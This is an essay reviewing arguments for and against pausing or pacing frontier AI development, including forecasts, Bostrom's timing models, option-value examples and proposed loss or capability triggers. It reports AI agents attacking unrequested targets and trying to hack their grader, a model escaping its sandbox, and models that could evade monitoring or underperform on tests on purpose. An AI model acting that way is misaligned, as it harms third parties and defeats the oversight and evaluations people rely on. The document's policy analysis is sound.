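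Nikola Jurkovic, an AI safety researcher, is more concerned with when a slowdown happens than with what form it takes. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), he suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. The leading company might fail to solve alignment while AI was rapidly improving itself, and he argues that in many such cases only a pause or aggressive pacing within the next 6 to 12 months would prevent a catastrophe. He therefore favours campaigns that could succeed in that time, such as lobbying the companies directly or seeking a law or executive order in California. He would turn to the federal government if there were a much worse incident than any so far.

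His forecasts have moved a lot. In December 2024, in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, he expected AGI in 2027. In February 2026 he moved his median to the end of 2029, because his predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too bold. Nine months later he was forecasting superintelligence, which usually means something more capable than AGI, for early 2028. Anyone who gives up slower work to follow a one-year plan is relying heavily on his most recent forecast.

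### Pacing without a halt

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues for slowing down without stopping. He says he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up AI development and because of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident in 2026. In that incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

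His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic has committed to doing. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research. He opposed a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument supports slowing down late, when researchers can learn more from the models, and Alexander's backup plan depends on the same idea. Christiano's point about theft,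 however, is a reason to act earlier.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. He therefore accepts a mild version of premise 4, in which developers have to satisfy outside evaluators about their models, but he doesn't think they must stop training until they can prove the whole project is safe.

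Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes the risks worse but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his plan. OpenAI's and SpaceX's chief executives welcomed the plan, which may mean they share Amodei's fears or expect to lose little by it. Karpf's worry applies most to the voluntary steps, and would be less serious if a law set the pace and someone outside the companies enforced it.

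### Two precautionary principles

Premise 4 is a version of the precautionary principle, an idea from environmental policy that comes in weak and strong forms. Governments adopted the weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The philosopher Daniel Steel defends a similar rule in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). This kind of rule doesn't specify which measures to take, so a government could follow it by pausing AI or by paying for better security and evaluators.

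The strong form requires the developer to prove safety. The Wingspread Statement, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists, places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Cass Sunstein rejects such strong versions in *Laws of Fear* (2005), the best-known discussion of them. The argument for a ban until developers can show safety needs something close to the strong form. *AI pause will likely backfire* places the burden on those who want a pause, because societies don't pause most new technologies. That is a fair starting point for an ordinary technology, but premises 1 to 3 are reasons to think advanced AI isn't one.

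Sunstein's main objection is that the strong form of the precautionary principle also forbids the precaution, because delay carries risks too. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a long pause in AI could delay many such cures. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause could lead to permanent worldwide tyranny. Nobody can prove that either pausing or continuing is safe, so a rule that demands proof forbids both. Steel's solution is to require consistency, so that a version of the principle can justify a precaution only if the same version doesn't also rule it out.

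Supporters of a pause reply that a pause, unlike extinction, can be undone. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks too much regulation would do far less harm than too little. She thinks a society that stopped AI is unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable.

This reply works only for losses that humanity as a whole could never recover from, since a patient who dies during a pause has also suffered something irreversible. A pause might also be harder to reverse than Grace thinks. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, and that if investors lost confidence, only the slow general improvement of computer chips would remain. wolajacy also warns that superintelligence might never arrive,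 but slow improvement in chips is a reason to expect a long delay rather than a permanent one.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers a more careful test in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He thinks it is reasonable to focus on avoiding the worst realistic outcome when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, the riskier options could end unacceptably, and people care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees. AI arguably meets the first two conditions. Amodei would dispute the third, because he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Supporters of a temporary pause can answer that most of those gains would still be available afterwards.

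### Why wide timelines can favour an early start

If preparing for AGI takes years, uncertainty about when it will arrive can be a reason to start now, although people sometimes treat that uncertainty as a reason to wait for better forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster gives dangerously capable AI a 2% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived. The median date is then about 34 years away, in the early 2060s. The forecaster also gives a 23% chance of arrival by 2039. These are close to the odds for AGI implied by the median answers of the LEAP experts, who are hardly alarmists. Suppose also that it takes ten years to secure the companies, negotiate a treaty that inspectors can verify, and learn to predict how models behave. The chance that AI arrives before the preparations are finished is

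starting now: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

starting in five years: 1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26%

Waiting therefore adds about eight percentage points to the chance of being unprepared. If being unprepared raises the chance of extinction by ten points, waiting raises the overall risk of extinction by about 0.8 points. Tsimerman calculates that this amounts to more than 60 million lives lost on average.

A second forecaster has the same median but is certain that AI will arrive within five years of it. This forecaster loses nothing by waiting five years to start preparing, because the preparations will still finish about 15 years early. Since the two forecasters agree on the median, the first one's reason for hurrying comes entirely from the small chance of an early date.

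The calculation supports preparing early, which isn't the same as pausing. A pause would help the first forecaster too. If preparation started now and all development stopped for the first five years, AI could arrive too early only in the remaining five, and the chance of that would fall from 18% to about 10%. This assumes that everyone stops, that progress doesn't jump when the pause ends, and that researchers can prepare just as well without stronger models to study. But pausing in the last five of the ten years would reduce the chance by the same amount, so this forecaster doesn't need to halt development immediately.

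Jurkovic gives superintelligence an even chance of arriving by early 2028. On that forecast, a pause that begins in 2031 will probably come too late, and ten years of preparation won't be finished in time unless development slows. Mowshowitz argues that a good plan has to work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or much later. Better security and outside evaluators are useful in both cases, but an immediate halt is much easier to justify if the early dates are right.

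## The case against a pause and for other responses

People oppose a pause for different reasons. Some think the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented. Others think the usual argument for delay takes for granted whose future matters. A third group agrees that nobody knows what is coming, but would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can build AI.

### An operation on a dying patient

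In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks building superintelligence is more like a risky operation on a patient who will die without it than like Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He counts only the interests of people now alive, which is surprising because he is known for stressing the value of future generations.

In his simplest model, the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

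(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence only raised the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

When a reader objected to the 97% figure, Bostrom answered that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be misleading. The model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it leaves out much else that matters.

### How long the patient should wait

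Delaying AGI may make it safer. Suppose that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk of catastrophe each year. If the risk is 20%, a year's delay lowers it by two percentage points. But the average person also has a one-in-40 chance of dying during that year, and so of missing an 80% chance of a very long life. That loss also comes to two percentage points, so waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is above roughly 20%. In Bostrom's exact version, the best wait is eight months if the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%.

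The best delay before launch can be short when safety research progresses slowly. If the risk is 50% and research removes only 1% of it each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by half a percentage point but loses more than one point, so launching at once is better in the model. The best delay is also short when progress is very fast, because the safety work is soon finished.

Other assumptions change the date too. Some people value later benefits less. If they discount future years at 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 33 years and one of 40 as about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the launch-or-never model then drops from 97% to about 44%. Diminishing returns also favour caution, because ten extra years mean more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. A better quality of life after the launch favours haste. Each row of this table adds an assumption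 to the row above.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| Discount at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life is twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | Launch at once |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

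These results count less against a pause than Bostrom's comparison with surgery suggests. Irving puts the risk of extinction at about 50%. With that figure and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait is between about seven and eleven years in every row. But nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk, and at 1% a year the best wait ranges from zero to 29 years.

### Fast to AGI, then a short pause

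The later models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drop the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the actual system to study but haven't yet deployed it widely. In one scenario where AGI-ready systems already exist, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and at 5% a year for the five years after that.

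If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, which covers both fast periods and lowers the risk to about 26%. Another year would lower it by little more than one percentage point, while the deaths during that year would be a loss equivalent to nearly two. In several scenarios where AGI is still years away, reaching it sooner is better in Bostrom's model, because the fast learning can then begin sooner.

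This advice depends on researchers being able to learn a lot from a dangerous system without losing control of it or letting someone steal it. It also depends on safety tests. Bostrom models a policy of launching early if the system keeps passing them and later if it fails, which is sensible if the results are informative. They would be much less informative if the system could tell tests from real use.

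He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. One that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could leap ahead when the pause ended. He thinks a leading developer that uses up its lead to take extra precautions would avoid many of these problems, but says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

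### What the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom has left out future generations and can disown the resulting reckless advice by calling it a mere calculation. He also thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of everyone dying they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

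In the comments on his paper, Bostrom replies that he considers the interests of existing people only one ethical consideration to weigh against others. Several of his earlier papers examined what follows from counting everyone who might ever live. He adds that governments behave more as if they served their current citizens than as if they served all possible future people.

This is a fair defence of the exercise, but the result is fragile. One commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. In the model, about a quarter of the people now alive would die before this later launch.

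The same commenter pointed out that, under the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people. Anyone who cares at all whether humanity continues will think the first is worse, because the survivors in the second case could have descendants.

Readers also called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it more or less was, and said he had chosen it as an illustration. The number matters much less in his fuller models, since at a 3% discount rate even an endless life counts as only 33 years. But the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing matters a great deal. If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk at that discount rate would be about 15%.

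Medicine might also extend life without AGI, which would reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough could make the best date for AGI considerably later. One reader complained that he models safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely this breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow so far, but he gave no estimate.

### Whose future counts

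Counting future generations usually favours delay. If humanity could last for millions of years, a small reduction in the chance of extinction seems worth far more than getting new technology a few decades sooner. Bostrom made a well-known argument of this kind in 2003.

Some effective altruists object that this argument works for an asteroid but needs a further premise to work for AI. An asteroid could end civilisation, whereas AI systems that killed or displaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own. If those systems were conscious or had preferences that mattered morally, their future might be as valuable as a human one. A utilitarian impartial between species would then need some other reason to prefer the human future. The objectors suspect that most advocates of delay simply favour their own species. They grant that AI might lack consciousness or create a worse world, but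 say that advocates rarely argue for either claim.

Setting aside the far future, the objectors argue from the interests of people now alive. Suppose a ten-year pause lowered the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people a year would die during the pause. If AI could have saved all of them, about 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would have died to lower the risk by one percentage point.

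One reply is that people may reasonably prefer a human future without claiming that humans are special from every point of view. Their children and grandchildren will share much of their nature and culture, so they will probably continue much of what they care about. AI systems have a weaker connection to those values. The objectors answer that every generation already leaves the world to people with somewhat different values, and that AI trained on human writing would inherit something too. That is true, but how much it would inherit is an open question about generalisation, and training has produced unwelcome surprises before.

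Defenders of delay also argue that the burden of proof is on the objectors, because it is a bold claim that an AI civilisation would have equal moral value. The objectors think the uncertainty favours neither side and that people should suspend judgement.

Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* disagreed about what ordinary people value. One cited a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked a simple question about it. Another answered that governments plan for the climate and nuclear waste well beyond the lives of current voters, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if those now alive stayed happy.

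The objection shows that the usual case for delay relies on a value judgement. But indifference between a human and an AI future is also a value judgement, so the objection gives no independent reason to hurry. The calculation about people now alive depends mostly on its starting figures. If a ten-year pause lowered the risk from AI from 20% to 10%, it would remove ten points of risk of death and add 8.3 points from other causes. The benefit would therefore exceed the harm even if future generations were given no weight and AI would otherwise have ended all other deaths at once.

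### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI have no sound basis. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past records, and poker players can work out their odds from the rules of the game, but there are no comparable records or rules for AI catastrophe.

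"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will matter as much as electricity and spread as slowly. Factories gained little from electric power for decades, until their owners rearranged buildings and work around it. On this view, society will have time to adapt, and people and organisations will stay in control.

Governments should therefore choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, which means preparing to limit damage and recover from it. They doubt that governments can compromise between their view and fear of superintelligence, because some measures that reduce one danger increase the other. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power, leave many products with the same weaknesses, and limit the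 best safety research to those companies' staff. If someone then stole a model, a society that had relied on the restriction would have few other defences.

They also argue on moral grounds that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Häggström's demand for consent supports the opposite conclusion, since reasonable people can also reject the belief that superintelligence is safe enough to build. Which principle applies depends partly on whether AI development endangers people who never agreed to it, which is what the two sides disagreed about in the first place.

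A weakness in this position is that Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as the median outcome, while advocates of a pause worry mostly about outcomes far from the median. Preferring resilience to restriction also involves a rough judgement that a disaster nobody could recover from is unlikely enough to risk.

Since 2025, both men have allowed more for the possibility that they are wrong. In July 2026, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" something such as self-improving AI breaks the pattern. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study, among other things, how likely such self-improvement is. They still expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects, and they want resilience to become central to managing its risks.

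Some people accept the policies without accepting the forecast. The essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI is more than a new tool, and that this makes it even more important not to slow down work on defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

### If AGI arrives within two years

Narayanan and Kapoor designed their policies for change that takes decades. The policies meant to strengthen the press and labour markets would barely have begun to work after two years, but others could take effect sooner.

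Technical defences could help in time, at least against familiar threats. Software companies can already use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and Narayanan and Kapoor think automated searches for flaws tend to favour the defender. Nobody knows whether defenders would keep that advantage against an AI that hacks much better than any human.

A government could set up incident reporting within months. Reports of small failures can change minds, as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident changed Amodei's. But someone has to act on the reports, and reporting doesn't help if the first serious failure is irreversible.

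Research funding is a slower response. New grants could pay for better tests within a year or so, but deeper theory would probably come too late. Even optimistic proponents of learning mechanics allow a decade for solving their list of open problems. Funding would still be worthwhile, because AGI may take longer to arrive and AI might speed up the research.

The United States is now trying outside audits. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

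That timetable is fast enough to matter even if AGI arrives in 2027. But auditors may start work before there are common standards for judging companies. The companies will hire their own auditors, and since the commitments are voluntary, a bad report wouldn't necessarily stop anyone. In METR's work at Anthropic, a small team learned a great deal in 11 weeks, but the public never saw most of the evidence the team found most informative. At the current doubling rate, the length of task that models can complete grows by about 60% in 11 weeks, so an audit of this kind would have to be nearly continuous to stay up to date.

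Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing open models because competition spreads power and gives more people the means to defend themselves. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is hardest with open models, because nobody can recall a model once people around the world have downloaded it, whereas a government can revise its policy on funding or audits within a year.

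## What decides whether waiting is worth its cost

Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, but a company that postpones a project can usually still start it later. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open option value. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it for wild land that a developer could build on at any time but could never restore. They showed that people who expect to learn more about the land's value should be more reluctant to build now than a comparison of average costs and benefits would imply, even if they don't mind taking risks. The result depends on learning, because a developer who waits a year and learns nothing loses a year of benefits and faces the same decision.

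Some critics of delay ask whether, by the same reasoning, people should have postponed the Industrial Revolution. Industrialisation did great harm, but nobody in 1760 could have found out about climate change by waiting a decade. The case for delaying AI is stronger than the case for delaying industrialisation only if people would learn something during the delay that changed what they did afterwards.

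### A worked example

Suppose an advanced AI system is worth +100 if things go well and −50 if they go badly, and the two are equally likely. Building it now is worth 25 on average. Waiting a year costs 5, and with probability q researchers find out during that year which case holds. If they do, developers build only in the good case, which is worth 50 on average. If they don't, developers build anyway and get the average of 25. Waiting is therefore worth

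50q + 25(1 − q) − 5 = 25q + 20

which beats 25 only if q is more than 0.2. If researchers have a one-in-ten chance of finding out, developers should build now, although they have no idea which case they are in.

Higher stakes alone don't change this. If the outcomes are +1,000 and −950, building is still worth 25 on average, and waiting with no chance of learning is still worth 20. But even a small chance of learning is now worth much more. Waiting is worth 475q + 20, where q is the chance of learning, so waiting is better than building if q is just over 1% or higher.

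If the outcomes are +100 and −200, building now is worth −50 on average, so never building is better. Developers who wait and learn nothing will not build the system, so waiting is worth 50q − 5. That beats never building if q is more than 0.1. Waiting beats building now even if q is zero, but only because building now has such a large expected loss. Learning is useful here because it might show that the system is safe.

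The thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1 stay the same if developers can keep waiting until they find out, but they lose more in total. If q is 0.5, they wait two years on average and lose 10. If q is 0.1, they wait ten years on average and lose 50, which is as much as the knowledge is worth.

Researchers also rarely get a definite answer. Suppose the bad outcome is −50 again, and a year of research produces a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" that is right 60% of the time. Even after a verdict of "unsafe", building has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10, so developers would build either way and the research would be pointless. Waiting is worthwhile only if the verdict is right more than about 73% of the time.

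### Would researchers learn enough?

A halt to training would leave researchers with the models that already exist. *The Checklist*, a 2024 essay on what AI safety will require, argues that a company's safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology. Amodei and Bostrom also expect researchers to learn most from models close to the dangerous ones. If they are right, q is low during an early pause and higher during a late one.

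An experiment from April 2026 gives some support to both sides. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company gave a team of agents running on its model Claude an open safety problem, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores measured progress from the weak supervisor's performance alone to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

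This suggests that developers could use today's models to do far more safety research in a year than people could do alone. However, the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, so success on small models can mislead. That is a stronger reason to give safety researchers access to the large models companies already have than to build larger ones.

Much about existing models also remains unexplained. Nobody can say why the same fine-tuning makes some of them malicious and leaves others almost unchanged. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, with participation from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a misaligned trait more common. Before then, people had mostly discussed such pressures qualitatively. This kind of work needs training runs,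 but they don't have to be bigger than any before.

Experiments on today's models can't show whether a safety method would still work on a system much better than people at deceiving its evaluators. Building a somewhat stronger model would only partly fix this, because the results would again have to carry over to the next model. Stronger models help most if each is only slightly stronger than the last and researchers have time to study it.

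Estimates of the time needed differ widely. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, even with AI helping in the research. If the answer could come in any year and takes ten on average, q is about 0.1. In the example, waiting is then not justified when the bad outcome is −50, and only just breaks even when it is −200. Both men are guessing, and the true figure would depend on how many people worked on safety during the pause.

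### Would the pause hold?

Waiting keeps the choice open only if nobody else builds the system first. Suppose a rival with no better information has probability r of building it during the year, and everyone shares the consequences. If the bad outcome is −50, waiting is worth 25q(1 − r) + 20. When r is one half, q has to be more than 0.4 for waiting to be the better choice, compared with 0.2 when there is no rival.

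OpenAI has already tried pausing alone. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed-off test environment. Yet by November OpenAI had one of the world's strongest public models, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pause must have been short or narrow, or have come after most of the training. According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, though they might find it hard to agree.

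If American companies did agree, they would still have to consider China. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills as further ways to restrain China. Lifland objects that the American lead is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, he would restart and go as slowly as possible without losing. Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety research would take, because a modest lead may be enough if the research takes only a year or two.

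An international agreement would also need inspectors. They can count chips and visit data centres, but the computing power used to train a model is becoming a worse guide to its capability. Lawmakers have used 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a "frontier" model. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's December post, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, and many took far fewer. Some of these models were among the most capable anywhere.

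A fixed cap on computing power would also restrict developers less as methods improved. Estimates of how fast methods become more efficient range from about 1.9-fold to fourfold a year, so after three years a developer could do within the cap what once took about seven to 64 times as much computing power. But Kaplan thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, so limiting the total number of chips could slow a country's progress even if inspectors couldn't tell what each chip was doing.

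### What happens when the pause ends

People call the unused improvements that build up during a pause an overhang. Suppose models normally gain 10 points a year on some measure of ability. A two-year limit stops these gains, but researchers still find better methods worth 10 points. When the limit ends, companies apply all of these methods within three months, adding 10 points to the usual 2.5. Models are then 12.5 points better 27 months after the limit began, a gain that would have taken 15 months without it.

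The pause has therefore delayed that level of ability by a year, despite the jump. But models have gone through those 12.5 points in three months instead of 15, so researchers have had a fifth of the time to study the models in between. If researchers can learn most of what they need from existing models, two quiet years are worth more than the time lost later, but the pause may have made things worse if they need each new model to learn things they couldn't have learned before.

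Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang, meaning unused capacity that could speed up progress later. A limit on pretraining loss leaves better algorithms unused. If companies move chips from capabilities research to other work, they can move them back. If they delay releasing models, they accumulate strong unreleased ones. An overhang makes a slowdown harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time does good. The damage is smaller if governments or companies lift the limit gradually.

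Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms, so that fewer improvements pile up for companies to use later or for thieves to steal. But this restriction would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper and test it in a small experiment.

### Rules with a trigger

A conditional pause starts when a model reaches some measured level of capability, whatever the date. For example, companies could agree to stop when a model can carry out 80% of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. They would resume only after showing that they could prevent the harm this might cause.

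People don't have to agree on a forecast to accept such a rule. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2050 can both support the rule, because the second person expects it not to restrict anyone for many years. This is a considerable advantage when forecasters move their own dates by years within a few months. A conditional rule also lets researchers study stronger models before the pause, and companies don't have to give up anything they are already doing. Public support for a pause may grow as the evidence of danger gets clearer.

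An immediate pause is simpler to explain and harder to evade, and a faulty test can't delay it. A cautious threshold reduces the risk of a late trigger, and the 80% in the example is meant to leave some room for error. A more serious difficulty is that governments can take years to negotiate a treaty, so the rule will do little good if they wait for the trigger before they start talking.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

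In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out. He expects the main current methods of auditing models to get less reliable as loss falls.

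Limiting models' loss has an important advantage over limiting computing power. More efficient training methods lower loss, so a limit on loss covers improvements that a limit on computing power would miss. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase prefers loss for this reason, but is not sure it is the right measure.

Davidmanheim objects that loss per token isn't comparable between companies, because Anthropic splits text into many more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 210 nats. If one company splits the passage into 280 tokens and the other into 350, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. A rule against going below 0.70 would stop the second company but not the first. Outsiders can solve this fairly easily by giving every company the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which is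 the same for everyone.

Kaplan's three objections are harder to deal with. He points out that a limit on pretraining loss doesn't capture improvements from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also scored lower on capability, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining would have this weakness as companies turned to other ways of improving models.

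Ivanov estimates how much the omission matters. Downloadable models improved about half as fast at a fixed loss as they did overall, so if the leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. That would be a large effect, but companies facing a cap would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and the pace might then fall by less.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. This would cost them almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its loss is infinite even though it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, and they could also read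 the training code and briefly retrain the model to bring out any hidden ability. They would find it harder to judge a company that had a good technical reason to train its models on something other than predicting the next token.

His third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. This is the most serious of the three objections because, if he is right, the limit could increase the danger it was meant to reduce. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

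Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway. They think the benefit of having any real standard would probably outweigh this effect, since companies could later add limits on other kinds of training. They may be right, but only if companies add those limits soon. At the rate Cotra and Denain found for 2026, OpenAI could reach a limit of 0.70 within months.

### Anthropic's alternative

Kaplan would still track loss, but would also measure the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggests combining these measurements with a waiting period that Amodei had proposed, during which a company would not use its newest model to develop more capable ones.

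Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, adds that Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He imagines six more generations of Claude after AI begins to improve itself rapidly, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

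The option-value argument supports his criticism, because waiting is useful only for what people can learn in that time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so evaluators could do something similar in 60 to 90 days but not in 14. Amodei calls the 14 days a small first step and an experiment.

### What a trigger has to measure

A limit works well if the measured number rises or falls reliably with the danger. Engineers can set a safe pressure for a boiler because they know how strong the steel is and can calculate the pressure at which the boiler will burst. Nobody can similarly calculate the loss at which a model becomes dangerous. An index of test scores comes closer to measuring what a finished model can do, but it averages many tests, so a model could get much better at hacking while the average hardly changed. The danger also depends on what a model tends to do with its abilities,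 which researchers still can't reliably predict for new situations.

Past data can't fully settle whether a number is a good trigger, because companies behave differently once the number has consequences. Ivanov's formula fits 19 models whose developers had no reason to make their loss look bad. A cap would give them a reason, and the relation between loss and ability could then no longer hold. To rely on a number as a trigger, people would therefore need an explanation of why it is correlated with danger, as well as evidence that it has been in the past.

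Kaplan's measure of how well a model evades monitoring is closer to the danger, but a model that recognises the test could do badly on purpose. A base model is much less likely to do this when its loss is measured, because it has only learned to predict text. It therefore makes sense to use several measurements that fail in different ways, and to stop when any one of them reaches its limit.

Developers would also need a measurement to decide when to restart. In the example where the bad outcome is −200, a verdict of "safe" justifies building only if such verdicts are right more than two times in three. Nobody knows how often a verdict on a superhuman system would be right, and companies that want to restart have an interest in a favourable one. Larsen and colleagues therefore want an independent body to decide whether companies have kept to a limit. Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify who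 would decide.
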